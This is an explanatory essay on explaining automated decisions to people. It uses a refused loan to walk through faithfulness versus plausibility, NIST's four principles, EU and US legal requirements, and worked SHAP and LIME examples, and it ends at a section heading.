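# "Narrative science": explaining AI decisions to people, and the business case for doing so

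## What is meant by "narrative science"?

"Narrative science" is a loose label for explaining, in ordinary language, the decisions that software makes about people. Researchers call this field explainable AI, or XAI. Banks, employers and public agencies now use software to make many decisions that clerks once made, and people could ask a clerk for a reason. "Narrative science" is better known as the name of a Chicago company whose software turned data into prose, and historians of science use the phrase with a different meaning.

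### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies for a bank loan. The applicant has heavy debt and has made several late payments in recent months, but has held the same job for many years. The bank's software rejects the application, and the applicant asks why.

The refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person or case that software makes or largely determines. A decision is still largely automated if a loan officer signs whatever the software recommends. The software uses features, which are individual facts about a case, such as how much the applicant owes, how many recent payments came late, and how long the applicant has held the job. A model turns those features into an output, here an estimate of how likely the applicant is to fail to repay. In the systems at issue, a training program derives the formula for that estimate from records of past loans, instead of a person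 writing it by hand, and the formula can combine the features in a very large number of ways.

A model is a black box if people cannot tell by reading it how it gets from inputs to output. Noema's *AI Must Explain Itself* gives two reasons for the name: the code may be proprietary, or the computations may be so complex that even their creators cannot see the reasoning in them. Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, add that companies often withhold information about their systems to protect their profits. The applicant cannot tell secrecy from complexity, but disclosure fixes only secrecy. It does little about complexity, because even if a bank published every number in a complex model, the applicant still would not understand the decision.

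The model may also be only part of what produced the refusal. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that a working system can contain several models, logic that connects their predictions to actions, and business rules such as blacklists. The applicant might have an acceptable risk estimate but be refused under a fixed rule against anyone with a recent late payment, and an explanation of the model alone would miss that reason.

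A narrative explanation gives the reasons for a decision in connected, ordinary prose instead of a technical chart or list of numbers. For the refused loan, the applicant might read that their existing debts counted most heavily against them, their late payments raised the estimated risk further, and their long-held job helped, but not enough to make up the difference.

Some researchers would define the term more narrowly. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) distinguish narratives from mere descriptions. Their example is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car. The raw explanation is five numbers. The size of the loan (+0.13) pushes the prediction towards "bad credit risk", while her age (−0.12), renting (−0.04), the car (−0.03) and her sex (−0.03) push it towards "good".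 A description reports these numbers in five sentences, in order of size. A narrative starts with the loan amount, which counts against her, then presents her age as the strongest factor in her favour, adds the smaller factors, and ends with "good credit risk" as the combined result.

According to Cedro and Martens, a narrative explains why the model made its prediction, whereas a description only states the prediction. They say narratives differ in having a continuous structure, cause-and-effect mechanisms, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. Their example supports a more modest claim, because nearly everything in the story is already in the five numbers. The prose puts the factors in order, states the direction of each factor's effect in words and gives a sense of how the factors offset one another, which is useful to someone who has never seen such a list. It does not explain why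 the model treats being 22, or renting, as a point in a borrower's favour.

That gap comes from an ambiguity in the applicant's question. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why the system denied me credit from asking why I am not credit-worthy. Answering the first question takes a fact about the software, while answering the second takes facts about money, work and the habits of borrowers. A model can predict well without containing any of those facts about the world, since it may rely on stand-ins that correlate with the real causes. Chao and colleagues report two terms for this distinction from XAINES, a research project on explaining AI through narratives. "ML narratives" describe the reasoning inside the model, and "domain narratives" describe the outcome in terms of events in the world. The statement "people who fall behind while deep in debt often default" belongs to a domain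 narrative, and it may well be true of borrowers even if it played no part in the refusal.

Researchers therefore judge explanations by two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Usage varies a little. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) counts an explanation as plausible when it is logically consistent and agrees with domain knowledge. Suppose the bank's letter gives the late payments as the main reason for the refusal, when the debt in fact counted most. The applicant believes the letter, spends a year paying every bill on time, and applies again with the same debt. Martens and colleagues give a starker case, also from credit scoring, in which the explanation cites "employment stability"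 although the model does not use it. Our applicant, who has spent many years in one job, would probably believe a favourable comment about steady work.

A faithful explanation can also sound wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models write explanations of decisions from several datasets, including German Credit, a set of loan records that researchers often use for tests. In those records, three facts that sound bad for an applicant actually helped: having no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". These three account for 43% of the German Credit cases where the written explanation got the direction of a fact's influence wrong. An accurate letter would have had to tell people that their lack of a checking account counted in their favour, which few would believe without further explanation.

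*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a test of written explanations for credit risk, cites experiments in which readers preferred explanations by language models to raw tables of numbers. It concludes that a wrong narrative is therefore worse than a wrong table. People tend to accept a well-written paragraph without the scrutiny they give a table.

### The company called Narrative Science

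The company grew out of StatsMonkey, a program that wrote baseball stories. John Templon, a sportswriter with a physics background, and Nick Allen, a computer scientist turned journalist, built it as graduate students at Northwestern University, near Chicago. Its only inputs were a game's box score and play-by-play record. According to Levin's *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business*, the program picked out the important plays and players, chose a story line to suit the game, and published under the byline "The Machine". *McCormick Start-Up Featured in BusinessWeek*, from the McCormick School of Engineering, reports that it also supplied a headline and a photograph of the player it ranked most important.

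Kris Hammond and Larry Birnbaum, the professors whose Intelligent Information Laboratory had produced the program, founded Narrative Science with partners in 2010 and licensed the software from the university. The chief executive, Stuart Frankel, told BusinessWeek, "There's no human author and no human editing." An early customer was the Big Ten Network, a college sports channel. According to Nieman Reports, scorekeepers e-mailed their data and a story appeared online within minutes. This filled a gap in coverage, since Northwestern's own student paper reported on only about a quarter of the season's baseball games.

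The business soon moved away from news. Its main product, Quill, wrote prose from structured business data and went on to produce millions of stories, from game recaps to summaries of quarterly earnings, according to the McCormick School of Engineering's *Faculty Startup Narrative Science Featured in Business Insider*. A February 2016 New York Times article, which the school reprinted in *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science*, reported that the company had 80 employees and 70 customers. Most customers were in fields such as finance and consulting, including Credit Suisse and Deloitte, and used the software to write reports explaining the figures in investment portfolios, trading records and market statistics. Salesforce, a business software company, bought Narrative Science in 2021.

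So the company mainly sold explanations of data about the world. A portfolio report explains to a client why the fund lost money in March, and a baseball recap explains to a parent how the game turned in the eighth inning. In both cases, the events happened outside the computer, and anyone can check the figures that record them. Explaining a refused loan is a different problem. Software like Quill could have written an accurate summary, in good English, of the applicant's debts, late payments and years in the job, but that would not have explained the refusal. The applicant already knows what is in the file but hasn't been told what the model did with it.

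Writers at the time treated automated journalism and the explanation of AI decisions as separate tasks. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), a position paper by Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites StatsMonkey as an example of automated journalism about real events and data. It then proposes a separate use of narrative, in which an AI system explains its own behaviour as a story. Riedl argues that any procedure can be told as a narrative, that narratives handle "what would have happened if" naturally, and that the human mind is tuned to stories. Riedl hypothesised, but did not test, that people without technical training would therefore find such explanations easier to follow. Diakopoulos's *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* mentions Narrative Science as a producer of news articles, but when it discusses who must answer for a decision,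 its examples are software that detects fraud or ranks teachers.

The tasks overlap once somebody has worked out how much each feature influenced the loan decision. Those results are data, so a program that writes prose from data can write them up. But the writing technique does not include the analysis that produces those results, which is not needed to write up a box score or a trading record.

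### Storytelling as an audit trail

Steve Lohr, a technology reporter for The New York Times, is a prominent source of the idea that stories could make automated decisions acceptable. He begins *Why Data Science Needs Story Telling* by observing that data scientists had been honing their methods on advertising, where errors do little harm. Claudia Perlich, then chief scientist at an ad-targeting firm, told Lohr that the worst outcome of a faulty algorithm was that someone saw the wrong ad. (A decade later, Perlich co-wrote *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.) But the same methods were spreading to medical diagnosis, crime prevention and loans. New lenders were judging borrowers by their social network connections and even by how they filled out online forms. Rajeev Date, an investor in such lenders and a former official of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found it "disquieting"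 that people could be subject to a decision without knowing the reason.

Lohr then quotes Danny Hillis, an artificial intelligence expert, who called "story telling" the key to making the technology work and making it "acceptable to society". Lohr immediately qualifies this, saying that what is needed is less a literal story than "an understandable audit trail that explains how an automated decision was made". Hillis's remark also appears in a speech that Lohr gave in Connecticut in November 2015, printed as *Civility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the speech, Lohr accepts that most people neither know nor care how an automatic transmission works, but argues that decisions with a critical effect on people's lives "can't be a black box". The speech also includes a question from Hillis, absent from the essay, about how much of a given decision is the machine's and how much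 is human.

Hillis speaks of acceptance, which a story can win without being true. Lohr interprets the story as an audit trail, which is worthless unless it is accurate. Diakopoulos uses "audit trail" more strictly, for a stored, step-by-step record of the correlations and inferences a system made in reaching its prediction. For a complex model, such a record would be exact but almost unreadable, so the main difficulty is making it "understandable", as Lohr requires. Lohr seems to have seen this, and warns that it will take "hard work and real science" to make storytelling more than "a comforting illusion". Lohr names Kris Hammond of Narrative Science as one of the people working on the problem, which is perhaps the closest link between the company's name and the explanation of automated decisions.

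*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) argues that AI could not at the time be explained by a story of its reasoning, and might never be able to explain itself by stories alone. It traces the expectation of such stories to Isaac Asimov's robot fiction of the 1940s, in which humans understand a robot's conduct by following its chain of thought, much as they would a person's. People ask for this kind of account when they regulate one another, and some proposals for regulating AI call for it too. The paper's argument is an objection to a literal reading of Hillis, in which the machine recounts its thoughts. It is a weaker objection to Lohr's version, because an audit trail need not resemble a train of thought.

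### What researchers call it

"Narrative science" has no founder, founding paper or agreed definition as a name for explaining AI decisions. The academic programme of that name studies how scientists use narrative in their own work, not automated decisions. LSE's *What is narrative science?* describes it as an inquiry into the philosophical, historical and social functions of narrative in the sciences. The programme led to a book, *Narrative Science* (2022), edited by Mary Morgan, Kim Hajek and Dominic Berry, with cases from geology to biological engineering.

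The established name for explaining AI decisions to people is explainable AI. Martens and colleagues define it as the research field that develops and applies algorithms to explain the outputs of AI systems. They trace the term to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, but say the need for explanations goes back much further. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate", which held that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language. By the 1990s researchers were working on ways to understand neural networks, which are black boxes.

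Researchers have several names for prose explanations of AI decisions. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) calls them "XAIstories", Cedro and Martens write of "XAI Narratives", and Chao and colleagues prefer "data storytelling", a term from business analytics. In much of this work, researchers add a second complicated program to make the first understandable, which Martens and colleagues regard as ironic. After the model has produced its output, a separate algorithm examines it from outside and identifies which features seem to have mattered. A template or a language model then puts the result into sentences, so an applicant who asks a bank why it refused them is likely to receive an answer from software that had no part in the decision.

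## What should an explanation of an automated decision achieve?

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on who wants it and why, since an explanation that serves one purpose can easily fail another. A refused loan applicant wants to understand the refusal, contest it if it is wrong, and do better next time. A loan officer who sees the software's estimate needs to know when to follow it and when to overrule it. Developers look for faults in the model, regulators check whether the bank is obeying the law, and the software's seller wants people to accept its output.

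### One refusal, several audiences

Suppose the bank writes that it would have granted the loan if the applicant had owed 6,000 euros less. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to change. It is good advice because it gives the applicant a target, although the bank may have replaced the model by the time they reach it. It is close to useless as grounds for a complaint. One of the late payments on file may be a clerical error, and correcting it would also have led the bank to approve the loan, but the applicant cannot learn this from an explanation that mentions only debt.

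A list of the late payments would be more useful to the loan officer, who can compare it with bank statements. If all the late payments fell in two months when the applicant's employer paid wages late, the officer has a relevant fact that the model's features did not include, and a reason to overrule the estimate.

A developer needs to see many cases at once. In the German Credit records, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour. In one letter that would look odd, but across several hundred it would suggest a fault in the data, or in how the bank once chose its borrowers. Regulators also need many cases. If they suspect that the bank refuses women more often than men with the same finances, no single letter can show whether it does, however accurate it is. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, make the general point that an explanation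 of one decision is not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy or acceptable.

The seller's aim differs from the others because a false explanation can serve it as well as a true one. It has also long motivated research in the field. Miller (2017) writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that interest in explainable AI revived partly because ethical concerns or lack of trust kept people from taking up AI applications, and researchers hoped that users who understood a system would trust it. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that the company may want an explanation to win trust, while the recipient wants to know the cause. The company chooses what to disclose, so it can steer people away from contesting a decision. For example, it might attribute a refusal to the applicant's postcode, which sounds acceptable but may stand in for a legally protected characteristic such as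 ethnic origin.

### What people want when they ask why

Miller thought that researchers in explainable AI relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay reader will find useful. Miller therefore surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew out several findings for explainable AI.

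Explanations are contrastive. People ask why something happened instead of something else they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. In Miller's running example, a user asks a program that sorts pictures of arthropods why it labelled one a spider instead of a beetle. "It has eight legs and beetles have six" is a sufficient answer, even though spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theme, points out that this makes explaining easier, because the explainer only has to find the difference between the two cases and doesn't need to know every cause of either.

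People often leave the foil unstated, so the same question can need different answers. Two applicants might both ask the bank, "Why did you refuse me?" One got a loan from the same bank last year with the same debt and wants to know what has changed, so the answer is the late payments. The other has in mind a colleague who also pays late now and then but owes very little, so the answer is the debt.

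Miller also found that explanations are selective. An event may have countless causes, but people expect to hear one or two, and they tend to choose what was abnormal over what was always there. This bias is a problem in the loan case. The late payments are recent and unusual, while the debt may be years old, so a person would naturally blame the late payments, even though the model gave more weight to the debt.

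Explanations are also social, in that the explainer adjusts them to what the other person already believes, usually over several turns of conversation. Miller's imaginary user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and learns that the program only classifies arthropods. A bank that sends one standard letter cannot respond to such an objection.

Another finding is that people are dissatisfied with a statistical explanation unless they also hear the underlying cause. This is a problem for explaining the decisions of statistical models. "Borrowers with your record default more often" may be the most faithful explanation a bank can give of such a decision, but it doesn't explain why those borrowers default.

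Most of this evidence is about how people explain things to each other. Miller's case for applying it to software rests partly on other researchers' argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human-like explanations from them. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it on people who had been refused a loan. The findings also concern what people look for and accept in an explanation, so they are a better guide to plausibility than to faithfulness.

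Mittelstadt and colleagues use Miller's findings to criticise how most explainable AI methods work. These methods build a simple model that imitates the complicated one, either for all cases or for cases similar to a particular one, and present the imitation as the explanation. The researchers compare such models to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use Newtonian physics safely, but someone who mistakes a simplified credit model for the real one doesn't know where it stops being accurate, and may plan their finances around a relationship that holds only for small changes.

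Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer contrastive explanations of the "if your debt had been lower" kind, including a method that the three of them had proposed. Such an explanation doesn't need an imitation of the model, because one can run the real model on the altered application and check the result. They admit that the method returns a single alternative case, which doesn't help if the person cares about a different one. An applicant who cannot reduce their debt learns little from a debt target of 6,000 euros. Some philosophers also doubt that contrast should be so important in a theory of explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues ultimately want dialogue, in which people can question an explanation and argue about whether the decision was justified. In 2019, they judged that the field was largely failing to provide it.

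### NIST's four principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tried to turn these aims into properties that people can test. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the final version. They do not think every AI system has to explain itself, but one that does should meet four principles:

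- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The "explanation" principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could meet it with gibberish. The "meaningful" principle requires an explanation to be intelligible, but an intelligible explanation can still be false, so accuracy is a separate requirement. Explanation accuracy is close to what other researchers call faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues stress that it differs from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a bank can accurately explain how its model reached a wrong decision.

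Being accurate and being meaningful can also conflict. A neuroscientist explaining a new finding to a friend leaves out most of the detail, and the friend understands it better as a result. A tornado warning rightly gives almost no detail, because people have to act quickly. The principles therefore allow different levels of detail. That is reasonable, but a bank could use this flexibility to defend an explanation such as "insufficient credit profile", which is brief and easy to read but gives the applicant little information about the reasons for the decision.

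The last principle matters most to the loan officer. Phillips and colleagues illustrate it with a program that identifies birds. The program should report that it found no bird when shown an apple, and that the picture is too poor to name the species when shown a blurred photo of a bird. Similarly, a loan applicant who has just moved from abroad may resemble nobody in the bank's records. A system that met the principle would pass the application to a person instead of producing an estimate and a fluent reason for it.

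Phillips and colleagues open with a story about one author's father, who had cancer. An oncologist went through the treatment options and answered questions, and the father came to trust the treatment. The authors present this as something explainable AI could support. It is a good example of a meaningful explanation and the trust that follows from one, but the father was in no position to judge whether the explanation was accurate.

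NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, also distinguishes explainability from interpretability. Researchers, including Miller, often use the two words as synonyms. In the framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. Suppose the model put the applicant's risk of default at 18%. An explanation of the mechanism would cover how the debt and the late payments combined to produce that figure. To explain what the figure means, the bank could say that about 18 in 100 similar borrowers failed to repay, and that it refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. The applicant might find that more useful than anything about the model, and the bank could write it without looking inside the model.

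### "Explanatory AI"

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) go further in *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* and make the user's understanding the main goal. They argue that explainable AI answers the question "How did the AI decide?", which mainly interests technical staff, while people who have to act on a recommendation ask "Why does this make sense?" Their "explanatory AI" would use large language models, which are trained on text and can write and answer in ordinary language, to produce stories, analogies and replies to follow-up questions. They rank effective communication above technical transparency, but intend explanatory AI to complement explainable AI, which would still be used for debugging and audits.

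The main example is a hospital system that recommends reducing a patient's medication. A conventional method gives a number for each feature: age +0.12, recent blood pressure −0.08, and kidney tests +0.15. The explanatory version is a sentence recommending a lower dose because the patient's blood pressure has been consistently good and some decline in the kidney tests makes a gentler treatment wise.

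A nurse would certainly rather read the sentence, but it leaves out age, which had the second-largest number. It also presents both blood pressure and kidney function as reasons for the lower dose. Their numbers have opposite signs, so they pushed the output in opposite directions, and the sentence must have one of them backwards. This illustrative example shows how easily a sensible medical story can replace the system's actual reasons.

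Meske and colleagues also studied healthcare professionals, who consistently preferred explanations that fitted their context over technical transparency. This preference is evidence that the explanations were meaningful in NIST's sense, but it cannot show that they were accurate, since readers do not see the computation. A bank that told a refused applicant only why the refusal made sense would be defending its decision without explaining how it was made. The approach is safer where there is no decision to explain. If a new nurse asks why stroke patients need turning every two hours, the answer is medical knowledge that anyone can look up.

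### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In those two cases the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to find out what data an organisation holds on them and, where it makes automated decisions of this kind, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

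Scholars disagreed for years about whether that phrase created a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who co-wrote *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argued in 2017 that it did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in a case over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to justify properly why it could not. The court that had to enforce this judgment did not know exactly what the company had to hand over, so it asked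 the CJEU.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

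The German data protection site datenschutz notizen explains that this right comes from reading Article 15 together with Article 22. It therefore covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and a bank might hope to avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. An earlier CJEU ruling makes that harder. In December 2023 the court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

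"Actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful, and "intelligible" is close to NIST's "meaningful". The ruling requires both, so a story that makes sense of the refusal but isn't faithful would not satisfy it. The rules may still change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to automate decisions that a contract requires.

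*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act creates a newer, broader right. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The person affected can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the bank's refusal resulted from a fixed rule against recent late payments, the bank would have to explain that rule as one of the main elements, as well as the model's role.

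The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the general date of application in the amended *Article 113* is still 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the requirements for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the uses affected. But the delay covers only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is not in any of them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats 2 August 2026 as the starting date for every remaining provision that the amendment did not postpone.

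So the right to an explanation appears to have applied since August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is less clear, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. A bank could argue that there are not yet any high-risk systems for the right to apply to. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list, which already exists. A transitional rule in the amended Act also exempts systems already in service before the high-risk requirements start to apply, until their design changes significantly. On a plain reading, a bank that keeps its present model unchanged could stay outside Article 86 well beyond 2027.

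Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. This requirement comes more directly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act than from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Phillips and colleagues mention as one of the laws behind the demand for explainable AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

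The official commentary on Regulation B is stricter about whether a lender's reasons are accurate than about whether they help the applicant. A lender that relies on a scoring system must name factors that the system actually scored, even if the applicant will not see how they relate to repaying a loan (the commentary's example is the age of a car). But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is sufficient, so the applicant has to work out that theirs was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An American notice can therefore report the scored factors accurately and still leave the applicant with little idea of what to do next.

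The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from doing so. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot choose the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item is not the real reason. The bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But the circulars only interpret a duty that comes from the statute and Regulation B, so lenders must give applicants their reasons whether or not the bureau stands by its guidance.

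### The human standard

One objection is that nobody holds human decision-makers to the same standard. A loan officer can refuse someone on a hunch and then write "insufficient income", and no one will examine the officer's brain to see whether income was the cause.

Phillips and colleagues reviewed the evidence on human explanations against their own four principles and concluded that people's explanations of their own decisions are "largely unreliable". In experiments on "choice blindness", people misremember what they chose and then give reasons for a choice they never made. People are also wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone, and they often seem to decide first and find the reasons afterwards. Explaining a decision can make it worse, because experts do much of their work automatically and putting it into words interferes with it. Most kinds of explanation that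 forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or confusing.

If software predicts repayment better than loan officers do, a rule that makes banks return to relying on hunches could leave applicants worse off. This is a real drawback, but people disagree about how large it is. Phillips and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a model simple enough for people to read is often just as accurate as a black box.

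The objection also exaggerates how free human lenders are. Regulation B requires reasons for a refusal whether a loan officer or a model made it. Those reasons are useful even if the officer has little insight into their own mind, because an applicant who is told "insufficient income" can check that against a payslip and dispute it. A fault in a model can also affect more people than one loan officer's prejudice, because the bank applies the same model to everyone and the fault recurs in every similar case.

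The best reply may be that software can meet a higher standard than people can. A bank can lower the debt in an applicant's file, run the model again to see whether the refusal stands, and repeat the test with every other feature. It can't test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember the file.

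## How can one tell which facts drove a decision?

Most methods for explaining a single decision change facts in the application and run the model again. They differ in which changes they make and how they summarise the results, so two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

### The refused loan in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The model predicts a 20% risk of default for a reference applicant, who has ordinary debt, no late payments and an average length of employment. It predicts 44% for our applicant, who has heavy debt, several late payments and long employment. The bank refuses anyone above 35%.

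To find out where the extra 24 points come from, an analyst gives the reference applicant our applicant's debt, late payments and long employment, separately and in every combination:

| Facts taken from our applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Debt | 38% |
| Late payments | 29% |
| Long employment | 14% |
| Debt and late payments | 59% |
| Debt and long employment | 26% |
| Late payments and long employment | 23% |
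| All three | 44% |

In the table, the effect of debt depends on the applicant's other facts. Heavy debt adds 18 points for the reference applicant (20 to 38), 30 for someone who already has late payments (29 to 59), 12 for someone with long employment (14 to 26), and 21 for someone with both (23 to 44). An analyst who adds the facts one at a time will therefore get a different figure for debt depending on when they add it.

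The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players, solves this by averaging each fact's contribution over every possible order. Three facts can come in six orders. Debt comes first in two of them (18 points each), last in two (21 each), directly after late payments in one (30) and directly after employment in one (12). The average is 20. The same calculation gives +14 for late payments and −10 for long employment. These three numbers are the attributions, and they add up to the 24-point gap.

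The general formula for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v(S)* is the prediction when the features in *S* come from the applicant and the rest from the reference, so each value of *v* is one row of the table. The bracket is how much adding feature *i* to *S* changes the prediction. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

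Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the attribution method SHAP on Shapley values. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

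Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Three features give eight combinations, but the twenty features in the German Credit records give more than a million. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that the problem is computationally hard in general. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations, or uses shortcuts for particular types of model, such as decision trees. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates a range that provably contains the exact value.

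The table also gives two counterfactual explanations. Without the late payments, our applicant's risk would have been 26%, and with ordinary debt it would have been 23%. The bank would have approved the loan in either case. So although debt has the larger attribution, clearing up the late payments alone would have been enough.

### Choosing the reference applicant

If the analyst instead compares our applicant with someone who owes just as much but has no late payments and an average length of employment, that person's risk is 38%, so only 6 points need explaining. Late payments now get +19.5, long employment gets −13.5, and debt gets 0 because both applicants owe the same amount. The main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to late payments, although the model and the applicant are the same.

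Both answers are correct. Miller found that most "why" questions imply a comparison, and each answer fits a different one: "Why me and not an ordinary customer?" or "Why me and not my equally indebted colleague?" But the bank chooses the comparison, and the applicant may never learn which one it chose.

SHAP usually compares the applicant with an average over many people in the data. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each 1,000 euros of debt adds one point of risk, and the applicant owes 10,000 euros. If the average customer owes 6,000, debt gets +4. If the bank instead compares the applicant with its mortgage customers, who owe 15,000 on average, debt gets −5 and appears to count in the applicant's favour.

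The analyst must also decide how to fill in the facts that do not come from the applicant. Drawing them at random from all customers can produce impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in one job. Drawing them only from customers who resemble the applicant avoids this, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a feature with no effect on the prediction may then get a nonzero attribution. If women in the records earn less on average, sex could get an attribution in a model that uses only income. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by drawing from similar customers, but then suggested treating the features as independent to make the calculation easier, which amounts to drawing from all customers.

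### LIME

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names LIME and SHAP as the two methods that researchers mostly study in credit scoring. LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and describes how a model behaves close to one particular case. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the application.
2. Run the black-box model on each copy and record its output.
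3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on close copies count most.
5. Report the simple model's weights as the explanation.

In mathematical form, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

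where *f* is the black-box model, *x* the original case, *z* an altered copy and *z′* a simplified description of that copy. *D* is the distance between copy and original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Ω is a penalty for complexity, for example a limit on the number of features in the explanation.

The eight rows of the loan table can serve as the altered copies. If σ is very small, only our applicant's row and the three rows that differ from it in one fact count for much. The simple model then gives debt +21, late payments +18 and employment −15. If all eight rows count equally, it gives +20.25, +14.25 and −9.75. Neither setting is wrong, and nothing about the loan determines how wide the neighbourhood should be.

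Lundberg and Lee proved that this kind of fit produces the Shapley values under one particular weighting. This version is called Kernel SHAP. With three features, the simple model has to match the 20% and 44% rows exactly, and the other six rows count equally. The result is +20, +14 and −10, as before.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple model if the black-box model is very irregular even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the simple model fits. The method has proved useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data, and found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word has nothing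 to do with religion, so the program would probably have failed on text from elsewhere.

### Searching for the smallest change

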